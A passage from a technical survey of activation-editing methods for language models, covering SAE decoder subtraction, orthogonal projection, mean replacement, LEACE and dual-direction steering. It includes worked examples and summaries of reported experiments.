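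These cases make the ablation incomplete, but a split can also make the subtraction point in the wrong direction. Suppose the activation contains only a feature along a unit vector v, with coefficient 1, and let w be a unit vector perpendicular to v. An SAE could learn the two decoder vectors 0.5v + 0.87w and 0.5v − 0.87w, each about 60 degrees from v, and activate both with coefficient 1. The w parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Subtracting only the first vector leaves 0.5v − 0.87w, which removes only half of the feature and adds a large component along w that was absent from the original activation.

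*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct such a single-direction component with zero error, and that two of these SAEs can have decoder vectors almost perpendicular to each other's. Ablating both entries removes the component exactly, but ablating only one, as if it were a complete feature, creates an error perpendicular to v. This error grows without limit as the angle between the decoder vectors and v approaches 90 degrees, and it can be large even when the reconstruction error is low.

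A researcher can look for splits by comparing SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains two SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points, ablates a feature in one and its closest match in the other, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output. Because the second SAE may have split the feature, the paper also approximates the original feature's contribution with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features.

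### Training for less overlap

Even with a perfectly read coefficient and a single decoder vector, the edit spills into every readout that isn't perpendicular to d_k. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this spill at its source by making the decoder vectors overlap less. Their bound on the squared difference between the ideal and actual output probabilities takes a simple form if K of the m features are present at a time, chosen at random, with independent coefficients of mean zero and variance σ². For an edit that changes one coefficient by δ, averaged over which feature the edit targets, the expected squared difference is at most

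½ ‖A‖² (m − 1) s (Kσ² + δ²),

where s is the average squared dot product between two different decoder vectors, and ‖A‖ is the most that the map from coefficients to output scores can stretch a vector. Lower overlap reduces both the cross-talk part of the bound, which contains Kσ², and the edit's own part, which contains δ².

The bound on the mismatch is more useful for this qualitative conclusion than for its numerical value. A version of the Welch bound implies that (m − 1)s is at least m/n − 1 in n dimensions. For 65,536 unit vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that minimum is about 27, however well training spreads the vectors out. The squared difference between two lists of probabilities can never exceed 2, so the mismatch bound is uninformative unless ‖A‖ or the coefficients are small. It was also loose in the paper's simulation with 12 features in eight dimensions, although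 the actual mismatch fell as the overlap fell.

In their Gemma 2 2B experiment, the SAE was halfway through the model and had 20 of its 65,536 entries active per token. They fine-tuned four copies on mathematics problems, with overlap penalties of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then kept each decoder fixed while adapting the encoder and the model's attention weights to it. To test the result, they found 12 features for male first names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem was active, they turned it off and inserted the feature for another name. All combinations of names and problems gave 3,960 cases.

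The intended new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% for every penalty and insertion strength tested. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased, with no clear change in accuracy.

These results are better evidence for more effective insertion than for fewer side effects. The edit is meant to put the new name into the answer, so the rise to 74.9% is an improvement in its intended effect. Steady accuracy shows little about overlap, because the unpenalised model was just as accurate and the name plays no part in the arithmetic. The share of the original answer's wording that survives the swap is a closer measure of side effects. It was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3%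 with the strongest. It rose more for swaps of animal names, from 76.1% to 81.9%. With the strongest penalty, the SAE also used only about two thirds as many dictionary entries as before, which might itself have made edits cleaner.

The retraining limits how far the result applies to other models. In these experiments, all information passed through the SAE, with no error term to carry what it missed, and the later layers had adapted to reading its output. In an untouched model, the later layers' readout vectors are already fixed. Training a new SAE with less overlap would change the vectors that a researcher subtracts but not what later layers read, and nearly perpendicular decoder vectors could match the network's own directions less well. Miller and colleagues have shown that a model can adapt to a dictionary with less overlap without losing accuracy. Testing whether such a dictionary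 gives cleaner edits in a model that hasn't adapted to it requires a separate experiment.

### Measured effects on other features

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measured spill in four untouched models. For each of 300 features per model, it added one unit of the feature's decoder vector to the activation at the last token, then compared the coefficients of a fixed panel of frequently active SAE features at a later layer with and without the edit. On average, steering one feature changed the coefficients of about 12–15 others by more than 0.05 in GPT-2 small, about 15 in Gemma 2 2B and 23–27 in Pythia-70M. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported ratios of features moved to effect size imply about three. The counts depend on the panel and the threshold, and one unit is a different fraction of a typical activation in each model, so they can't be used to rank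 the models.

If overlap between decoder vectors caused most of this spill, features with close neighbours in the dictionary should disturb more of the other features. This held in GPT-2 small, where the average cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features that moved. In Pythia-70M, the geometry of the SAE's vectors predicted that number poorly. The best single predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B was the size of the decoder vector's direct effect on the output scores. Decoder overlap is therefore an unreliable guide to spill, which is to be expected if later layers read along vectors other than the decoder vectors.

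*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) measures the effect of removing a feature in a similar way. It subtracts the feature's contribution from the output of a feed-forward block and measures the resulting change in another feature's coefficient, divided by that coefficient's standard deviation. It counts only changes of at least two standard deviations, a much stricter test than a shift of 0.05.

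### Comparison with random vectors

Any large enough edit can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to know whether subtracting a decoder vector has effects that subtracting an arbitrary vector of the same size doesn't. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared the two in Qwen3-1.7B. They chose three nearly perpendicular features connected with philosophical language and subtracted a constant multiple of their decoder vectors at every token. They tested one feature alone, all three together and 50 random directions, choosing strengths that distorted the activation about equally. In each case, the edited activation was 1.5–1.6 times as long as the original and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with it.

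The prompts included unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Steering against all three features sometimes produced text formatted like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three features, 1 of 90 with the single feature and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. On the recipe prompt alone, it flagged 4 of 12 answers with the three features and 2 of 400 with random directions. The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction as well as the size of the edit, though the counts are too small to clearly distinguish the single feature from all three.

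Subtracting random directions reduced the variety of words in the answers to 65% of normal, the same as subtracting the single feature. Subtracting the three features together reduced it to 56%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three features, matched for size and near-perpendicularity. None of the 360 answers contained the placeholders, but 8% to 54% of them, depending on the set, broke down in other ways, such as repeating a word, compared with 4% for the original three. So removing the philosophical features caused an unusual kind of damage, but not the most damage overall.

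These edits were constant and very large. The philosophical features were presumably almost inactive in soup recipes, so zero-ablation would hardly have changed those texts. Subtracting hundreds of units of each decoder vector instead pushed the coefficients far below zero. Such values never occur in SAE training, and the SAE's labels may not apply to them. One of the three features, for example, was most active when the model said that, as an AI, it has no feelings. On questions about its identity, the unedited model gave such disclaimers 87.5% of the time. Adding 500 units of the feature reduced this to 34.4%, and many answers became rambling discussions of the nature of thought.

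*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a randomly chosen SAE feature as its control instead of a random direction. Steering with a refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. Steering with the random feature pushed refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts.

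## Projecting a direction out

Subtracting a decoder vector relies on an encoder's estimate of how much of a feature is present. Orthogonal projection needs no such estimate. The researcher chooses a unit vector d and removes the activation's whole component along it:

h' = h − (d · h) d.

Projecting d out of h is the smallest edit that makes the reading d · h zero. Moving h at right angles to d leaves the reading unchanged, so the smallest edit moves h only along d. Because d · d = 1, the distance moved is |d · h|. In the general edit h' = h + (c − r · h)w, projection sets the readout vector r and the writing vector w to d, and the target c to zero.

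### Contamination by other features

If h is a sum of unit-length feature directions, the reading along d_i is

d_i · h = z_i + the sum over all other features j of z_j (d_i · d_j).

Projection subtracts all of this, including the cross-talk in the second term. The coefficient left on d_i is therefore minus the cross-talk, whatever z_i was. Projection removes too much when the cross-talk is positive and too little when it is negative. In the running example, with d_1 = (1, 0) for cats and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for happiness, it removes too much:

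| Text | h | Cat coefficient before | h after projecting out d_1 | Cat coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and happiness | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Happiness only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Cats only | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

After projection, the activations of both happy texts have a dot product of 0 with d_1 and 0.64 with d_2. Projection changes the second text's activation even though the text has no cats in it, and makes its cat coefficient negative. Zero-ablation with a correct encoder would leave that activation unchanged.

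Projection reliably removes the information about cats. It gives the first two texts the same activation, (0, 0.8), so nothing computed from that activation alone can reveal which text mentioned cats. Subtraction removes this information only if the encoder gets the coefficient right. But projection does not produce the activation of a happy text without cats, which is (0.6, 0.8).

### Two readings of the same edit

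If the first text is formal instead of happy, then h = 2.6d_1 + 0.8d_3, with d_3 = (0, 1). Projecting out d_1 removes exactly the cat component, because the formality direction is perpendicular to the cat direction and adds nothing to the projection onto it.

Geometry alone can't determine which description is correct, because for any d, any activation can be described as a multiple of d plus a single other feature perpendicular to d, and projection is exactly right under that description. To choose between descriptions, a researcher needs evidence about how activations vary across texts or how later layers use them. For instance, if activations from happy texts without cats consistently have a component of 0.6 along d_1, that favours the first description.

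Sentiment has the same ambiguity. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports a direction x for emotionally charged words in general and a direction y running from negative to positive. We could equally well use a positive direction p = x + y and a negative direction n = x − y. If x and y are perpendicular, projecting y out of a positive word's activation p leaves x. We can describe the result as a word that is still charged but has no sentiment or, since x = (p + n)/2, as a word that is half positive and half negative.

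Grammatical gender and social gender may overlap in a similar way. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated a grammatical gender direction from Spanish and French nouns for inanimate things, then projected it out. With their cleanest estimate, the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrank by 96–99%, depending on the model and language. The gap between occupation words such as "actor" and "actriz" also shrank, by 8–24%. Some of this second reduction is intended, because these pairs also differ in grammatical gender, but the measure doesn't separate the intended reduction from lost information about people's gender.

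The usual control for a projection is to project out a random direction instead. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, projecting out the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy on movie reviews from 100% to 62%, while random directions changed the results by less than 1%. This comparison is good evidence against general damage, but not against contamination. A random direction in a few thousand dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, while a fitted sentiment direction might overlap far more with related features.

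Projecting out a random direction isn't always harmless. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a random direction out at all 80 layers of a model, which changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers but not the behaviour under study. Wording is a very sensitive measure of damage, because one changed word can alter everything after it.

### Removing several directions

Suppose a researcher wants to remove both cats and happiness. Projecting out d_1 gives (0, 0.8), whose reading along d_2 is 0.64. Projecting out d_2 then gives

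(0, 0.8) − 0.64(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.384, 0.288).

The reading along d_2 is now zero, but the reading along d_1 is −0.384, so the second projection has partly undone the first. Projecting in the reverse order gives (0, −0.96), whose readings are zero along d_1 and −0.768 along d_2.

Alternating between the two projections eventually removes both readings. Each further step multiplies what remains in the plane by the cosine between the directions, which is 0.6 here. With a cosine of 0.99, reducing that remainder to 1% would take more than 450 steps.

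Joint projection removes the whole span of the directions, meaning every weighted sum of them, in one step. It leaves only the part of h perpendicular to both d_1 and d_2. In the plane, this part is (0, 0), so joint projection also removes formality, which lies in the same span.

One way to compute a joint projection is to make the directions perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure before removing them. Starting with d_1, the procedure replaces d_2 with the part of d_2 perpendicular to d_1, rescaled to unit length, which is (0, 1). Projecting out d_1 and then (0, 1) gives (0, 0). The order of the original directions doesn't affect this result, but it does affect what the intermediate directions mean. Starting with d_1 turns the supposed happiness direction into the formality direction. Starting with d_2 leaves d_2 unchanged and turns the cat direction into (0.8, −0.6), which is parallel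 to the readout vector (1, −0.75) that isolates the cat coefficient.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took the steering vector for one behaviour and subtracted its component along the vector for another. The adjusted vector still produced the first behaviour and could still produce the second. Overlap between the two vectors therefore didn't fully explain why steering toward the first behaviour also produced the second, perhaps because the second behaviour depends on some other direction.

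Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use data to find the directions to project out. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for a concept, projects out its weight vector, and repeats on what remains until a new classifier can no longer predict the concept. The product of these projections is itself a projection, because each classifier is trained on activations with the earlier directions removed, so its weight vector is perpendicular to them. This is not true of products of projections in general, as the example with cats and happiness shows.

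The drawback of INLP is that it removes many directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP for gender in word vectors with a single projection along the difference of class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

### Replacing the component by its mean

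A reading of zero need not be neutral. If most texts read about 1.6 along d, setting the reading to zero moves nearly every activation to an unusual place. Mean replacement sets the reading to its average m over a dataset instead:

h' = h − (d · h − m) d.

This corrects for the average cross-talk. The coefficient left on d is the feature's average coefficient in the dataset, plus the average cross-talk, minus the cross-talk in the current text. Suppose every text in the dataset is happy, and half have a cat coefficient of 2 while the rest have 0. The readings are 2.6 and 0.6, so m is 1.6, and every text ends at (1.6, 0.8) with a cat coefficient of 1, the dataset's average. But a text with cats and no happiness would end at (1.6, 0), with a coefficient of 1.6, because m includes 0.6 of cross-talk that this text doesn't have.

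If the goal is to imitate the absence of the feature, m should be computed from texts without it. For happy texts, this gives m = 0.6 and the correct activation, (0.6, 0.8).

For sentiment, there may be no fully neutral value of m. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) found that neutral sentences lie on a curve to one side of the straight line between positive and negative ones. Setting a positive sentence's reading to the average would therefore move it onto that line, away from the real neutral sentences.

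### LEACE

Orthogonal projection along the difference of class means already hides a concept from linear classifiers. LEACE hides it equally well with a smaller edit, by choosing the readout vector from data. The researcher supplies activations with labels for whether the concept is present. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent: every class has the same mean activation, the labels have zero covariance with every entry of the activation, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. To defeat every linear classifier, an edit therefore only has to close the gap w between the class means. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE does this with

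h' = h − (r · (h − μ)) w, where r = Σ⁻¹w / (w · Σ⁻¹w).

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together. Because the formula subtracts μ, it replaces the removed component with its mean.

The covariance matters because the average squared size of the edit is proportional to the variance of the reading r · h. LEACE uses the readout vector r that minimises this variance subject to r · w = 1. This vector gives little weight to directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. The same edit can be made by whitening the activations (transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions), projecting orthogonally, and then undoing the whitening. In the original coordinates, the projection is oblique.

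In the cat example, suppose the cat coefficient is 0 or 2 equally often and the happiness coefficient is independently 0 or 1. The gap w lies along d_1, and r is parallel to (1, −0.75), the vector that isolates the cat coefficient. LEACE then sets every text's cat coefficient to its average of 1 and leaves the happiness coefficient unchanged. If formality varied instead of happiness, r would be parallel to (1, 0), and LEACE would reduce to orthogonal projection with mean replacement. Unlike the geometry of the directions, the covariance provides evidence about which description fits the texts.

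It can't give a perfect readout when none exists. If happiness and formality vary independently and by the same amount, r is parallel to (1, −0.29). Scaled to read cats with weight 1, r also reads happiness with weight 0.37 and formality with weight −0.29. In all these cases, the edit still moves the activation along d_1, so it changes a later layer's readout along d_2.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and, strictly, only the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase face attributes from image activations. On new images, linear classifiers given a random image with the attribute and one without ranked the pair correctly only 54–55% of the time, close to chance, but small neural networks did so 86–90% of the time.

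### When concepts occur together

LEACE also changes features that are correlated with the concept, even if it reads the concept perfectly. Suppose 90% of cat texts are happy but only 10% of other texts are. The gap between class means is now 2d_1 + 0.8d_2, which includes happiness, and LEACE has to remove all of it. Working through the formula, the edit subtracts d_1 + 0.4d_2 from every cat text and adds the same vector to every other text. All cat coefficients become 1, but the happiness coefficients change too:

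| Text | Happiness before | Happiness after |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, with cats | 1 | 0.6 |
| Happy, without cats | 1 | 1.4 |
| Not happy, with cats | 0 | −0.4 |
| Not happy, without cats | 0 | 0.4 |

The average happiness coefficient is now 0.5 with or without cats, as the guarantee requires. A happy text with cats is now hard to distinguish from an unhappy text without them, since their coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. But among happy texts alone, we can now tell perfectly from the happiness coefficient whether there were cats.

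He and colleagues prove that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable. If a yes-or-no concept is associated with a yes-or-no task label, making the concept undetectable to linear classifiers overall must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable within at least one task class.

One experiment used LEACE on chest X-rays to remove the concept of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The task was to detect the collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear probe for collapsed lungs ranked pairs of images correctly 73% of the time, down from 91%. A small neural network lost only two points, so most of the information remained in a nonlinear form. Within groups of patients with the same diagnosis, the best classifier still detected chest tubes with a score of 77%, down from 87%. A variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each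 diagnosis group left the chest tube score at 77% but restored the linear probe for collapsed lungs to 87%. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs were very strongly associated in this experiment. Across 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them weakly associated, linear probes lost only one or two percentage points on average.

### Side effects in language models

Erasing a concept from a language model's activations also sometimes reduces performance on another task only slightly. When *LEACE* removed gender from the activations of the older language model BERT on short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

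Part of speech matters much more to a language model's predictions. The same paper removed it at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the model's loss at predicting text, in bits per byte. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. *LEACE* attributes the difference between the two methods to SAL's collateral damage. This is plausible, but SAL also doesn't preserve the mean, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an oblique projection.

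Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three methods for removing information about detailed part-of-speech labels from BERT, then tested its word predictions. The unedited model was 94.1% accurate. In their version, mean projection removes one difference-of-means direction per class.

| Method | Number of projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after as many random projections |
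|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

INLP did less damage than the same number of random projections, so we can learn almost nothing about part of speech from its effect. Mean projection and LEACE did far more damage than their random controls. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct labels back. Accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE and to 92.2% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the labels could replace.

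In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to remove gender stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. They edited the last layer of Llama models and measured how strongly each kind of information affected the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B before editing, a one-point rise in a word's factual score for maleness multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. SAL and LEACE both removed nearly all of the stereotype's effect, but they also reduced this factual multiplier to 3.5 and 7.7, respectively.

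Their own method, SPLICE, also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between activations and the factual score. It kept the factor at 13.4 in this model but raised it from 15.7 to 24.3 in Llama 2 7B, so an edit that preserves this covariance can still change the model's behaviour.

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all remove the same directions and differ only in their readout vectors, which are used to compute how much of each direction to subtract from an activation. Holstege and colleagues prove that all three methods lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of readout vector matters when the component that takes the edited activations as input stays fixed, as the later layers of a model do during an intervention.

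## Dual directions

Projection zeroes a reading that other features contaminate, and subtracting a decoder vector avoids the contamination only if the encoder finds the right coefficient. If we know the feature directions and they are linearly independent, dual directions give us an uncontaminated readout for each feature. Researchers also use dual directions as writing vectors, which produces a very different edit under the same name. ("Dual steering", which accounts for how a model converts its output scores into probabilities, is a separate method.)

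### Computing the dual directions

The dual direction r_i is a weighted sum of all the feature directions on the researcher's list, with weights from row i of the inverse Gram matrix:

r_i = (G⁻¹)_i1 d_1 + (G⁻¹)_i2 d_2 + … + (G⁻¹)_im d_m.

The dot product of the i-th dual direction with d_k is row i of G⁻¹ times column k of G, which is 1 if k = i and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, d_1 = (1, 0) for cats and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for happiness, so G has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 elsewhere, which gives

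r_1 = 1.5625d_1 − 0.9375d_2 = (1, −0.75),
r_2 = −0.9375d_1 + 1.5625d_2 = (0, 1.25).

We can also find r_1 geometrically. The part of d_1 perpendicular to d_2 is d_1 − 0.6d_2 = (0.64, −0.48), and dividing it by its squared length, 0.64, gives (1, −0.75). With more features, r_i is the part of d_i perpendicular to all the other directions, divided by its squared length. The dual's length is 1 divided by the length of that part, so a feature whose direction nearly lies in the span of the others has a very long dual. The dual also depends on which other features are in the list. If the list contains only cats, the dual of d_1 is d_1 itself.

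### Dual reading and dual writing

In dual reading, the researcher measures the feature along r_1 and moves the activation along d_1. For the text with h = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8), the reading r_1 · h is exactly 2, and the ablation gives

h' = h − (r_1 · h) d_1 = (0.6, 0.8).

This removes the cat coefficient and leaves the happiness coefficient at 1. It is the same edit as subtracting a decoder vector with a correct encoder.

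Dual writing swaps the two vectors. The researcher measures along d_1 and moves along r_1:

h' = h − (d_1 · h) r_1 = (2.6, 0.8) − 2.6(1, −0.75) = (0, 2.75).

The dot product with d_1 is now zero, and the dot product with d_2 is still 2.2 because r_1 is perpendicular to d_2. But the cat coefficient has fallen from 2 to −2.06, and the happiness coefficient has risen from 1 to 3.44. Since r_1 = 1.56d_1 − 0.94d_2, subtracting it subtracts some of d_1 and adds some of d_2.

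The table compares these edits with orthogonal projection. It also includes projecting out r_1, which is the smallest edit that makes the cat coefficient zero.

| Edit | h after | Dot product with d_1 | Dot product with d_2 | Cat coefficient | Happiness coefficient | Edit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracting 2d_1 (correct SAE coefficient, or dual reading) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
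| Projecting out d_1 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | −0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Dual writing | (0, 2.75) | 0 | 2.2 | −2.06 | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| Projecting out r_1 | (1.32, 1.76) | 1.32 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

No edit in the plane can preserve both measures of happiness, because keeping the coefficient requires moving along d_1 and keeping the dot product requires moving at right angles to d_2. The best choice therefore depends on which direction later layers use to read happiness. Dual writing leaves the reading unchanged if they use d_2, but more than triples it if they use r_2.

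### Longer edits and larger errors

For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, each dual has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), the minimum stretching factor that Samanta and colleagues derived. This length is about 2.03 at a cosine of 0.87. Setting a reading of 2.6 to zero by writing along the dual therefore takes an edit of length 3.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.87, compared with 2.6 for projection.

Dual reading amplifies noise, though it doesn't necessarily lengthen the edit. If the activation contains random noise of equal size in every direction, the noise in the reading is proportional to the length of r_1, so a cosine of 0.87 between the feature directions doubles the noise.

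Errors in the estimated directions can also cause contamination or spill. Suppose the researcher estimates happiness as d_2 + δ instead of d_2. The computed dual r_1 is perpendicular to the estimate, so its dot product with the true direction is −r_1 · δ instead of zero. An error of length 0.05 can cause contamination or spill of about 0.1 when the two directions have a cosine of 0.87, and about 0.35 when the cosine is 0.99.

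A ridge correction limits these drawbacks by adding a small number β to each diagonal entry of G before inverting it. With a cosine of 0.87 and β = 0.1, for each unit of intended change, the writing vector has length 1.60 instead of 2.03 but changes the other readout by 0.25. The plain direction has length 1 and changes the other readout by 0.87. As β grows, the ridge vector's orientation approaches that of the plain direction.

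### Steering one value among several

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested dual writing on answers to questions about climate change. They wanted to make a language model emphasise one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or future ethics. Their main directions were contrast directions, each computed by subtracting the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under a prompt that tells the model to adopt a persona with the value. The cosines between these four directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87.

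They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 questions, targeting one of four values at a time. A second language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasized each value more. The target effect is the percentage of comparisons that the steered answer won on the target value, with ties counting as half a win. Spillover is the same percentage averaged over the other three values, and the net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover.

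They also tried two other ways to build directions from contrasting prompts. ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts, and RepE takes the main axis of variation among the differences within many pairs.

| Directions | Target effect, plain → dual | Spillover, plain → dual | Net steering effect, plain → dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 55.2% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 42.9% | 5.9% → 14.0% |
| RepE | 53.3% → 57.5% | 49.6% → 49.5% | 3.7% → 7.8% |
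| ActAdd | 52.1% → 53.4% | 48.2% → 46.9% | 3.2% → 6.4% |

Directions from linear probes had cosines of at most 0.21 in absolute value, so their duals differed little from the originals. Plain steering along them had a net effect of 5.8%, and the correction didn't improve it.

Most of the gain for contrast directions came from lower spillover. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a large component shared by all four directions, which seems to make answers more opinionated in general. Dual writing removes most of this component. But its spillover was 42.9%, below the ideal of 50%, so the corrected answers placed less emphasis on the other values than the unsteered answers did. This counts as an improvement under the net steering effect, but if the aim is to leave the other values alone, the plain edit did better, at 49.4%. Dual writing has a similar side effect in the running example, where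 adding r_1 lowers the happiness coefficient.

Longer edits could also explain the gain. The published cosines imply that the duals are 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the original vectors, so the corrected edits were also longer unless Pan and colleagues rescaled them. A smaller test on 20 questions suggests that length doesn't explain the lower spillover. Tripling the strength of plain steering barely changed its spillover, from 63.1% to 62.7%. The same increase in corrected steering reduced spillover from 64.6% to 47.3%.

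Human annotators also compared a sample of 240 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. On the target value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. This supports the claim that the correction helps, but in the human labels the benefit came from a stronger effect on the target value.

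The correction also raised the net effect on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the directions and on which of the paper's two tallies is used. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the net effect by 2.5 to 4.7 points. It added 10 to 12.5 points with 8, 10 and 12 climate values, and 11.7 points with four values from medical ethics. Pan and colleagues describe the medical directions as close to orthogonal, but the largest eigenvalue of the directions' Gram matrix was 5.3 times the smallest. Four directions with equal cosines would have this ratio at a cosine of about 0.52. The medical directions therefore overlapped considerably, so the gain is consistent with the correction working by removing overlap.

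Corrected steering did worse than plain steering when a request combined two similar values. For social justice and future ethics, whose directions have a cosine of 0.87, the net effect was 15.5% with plain steering and 3.5% with corrected steering. Pan and colleagues attribute such reversals to large opposing coefficients. That explanation fits a request for technology and future ethics, where the published cosines imply that raising each requested reading by 0.5 means subtracting about 2.1 units of the social justice direction. It fits the worse case, social justice and future ethics, less well because no coefficient there is much larger than 1.

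They propose the ridge correction for these requests but leave open whether it helps. In a test on 20 questions with single targets, β = 0.1 lowered the net effect from 12.5% to 5.0% at one steering strength and raised it from 0% to 6.7% at another. These differences are probably mostly noise. The simpler method of instructing the model to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9%, not significantly different from the 14.0% for corrected steering.

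### Steering two traits together

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses dual directions to convert an activation h into one coordinate per steering vector. The coordinate for steering vector i is r_i · h, where r_i is its dual direction. The method either adds a fixed amount to a coordinate or sets it to a target value, then converts the coordinates back into an activation. The part of h outside the span of the steering vectors stays the same.

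In their main example, they tried to make a model less sycophantic but warmer. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the answer that showed the trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth only | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by adding to dual coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
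| Both, by setting dual coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The 12-point gain in warmth from adding to dual coordinates is puzzling. Increasing coordinate i by α and converting back gives h + αd_i, which is the same as adding the original vector directly. With two traits, the result is h plus both scaled vectors. If both methods use the same strengths, they should therefore produce identical activations.

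The appendices prove that the conversion is reversible and that steering a trait changes only its own coordinate. Both results are consistent with the two methods being the same, so they don't explain the difference. One appendix also describes the procedure as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which would be a different edit. The code may therefore differ from the written method, or the strengths may have differed. Either way, the gain isn't good evidence for dual directions.

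Setting the coordinates is a different edit from plain addition:

h' = h + (t_1 − r_1 · h) d_1 + (t_2 − r_2 · h) d_2,

where t_1 and t_2 are the target coefficients. The natural comparison is with setting the ordinary dot products one after the other. As with repeated projection, the second step then partly undoes the first, so the order matters. Dual reading removes this dependence.

Ogasawara and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, using pairs of related traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the setting of the other. The average standard deviation was 1.51 for plain addition and 0.83 for dual reading. When they set the dot products in sequence, it was 0.98 if the measured trait was set first and 0.36 if it was set last.

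Setting a trait last fixes its dot product exactly but lets its coefficient vary with the other trait. Dual reading instead fixes the coefficient and lets the dot product vary. In this test, the model's choices therefore seem to have followed the dot product more closely than the coefficient. Dual writing, which none of their methods uses, could fix both dot products at once by adding (t_i − d_i · h) r_i for each trait, where t_i is now a target for the dot product.

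Dual reading did better on open-ended answers. A judge model scored answers for six trait pairs from 0 to 10. Moving the measured trait from its low to its high setting changed the average score by 2.2 to 3.3 points with dual reading, 1.9 to 2.8 with plain addition and 0.1 to 0.2 with sequential setting. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, dual reading gave a wider range than plain addition when the second trait was low (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one when it was high (0.38 against 0.62).

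### More directions than dimensions

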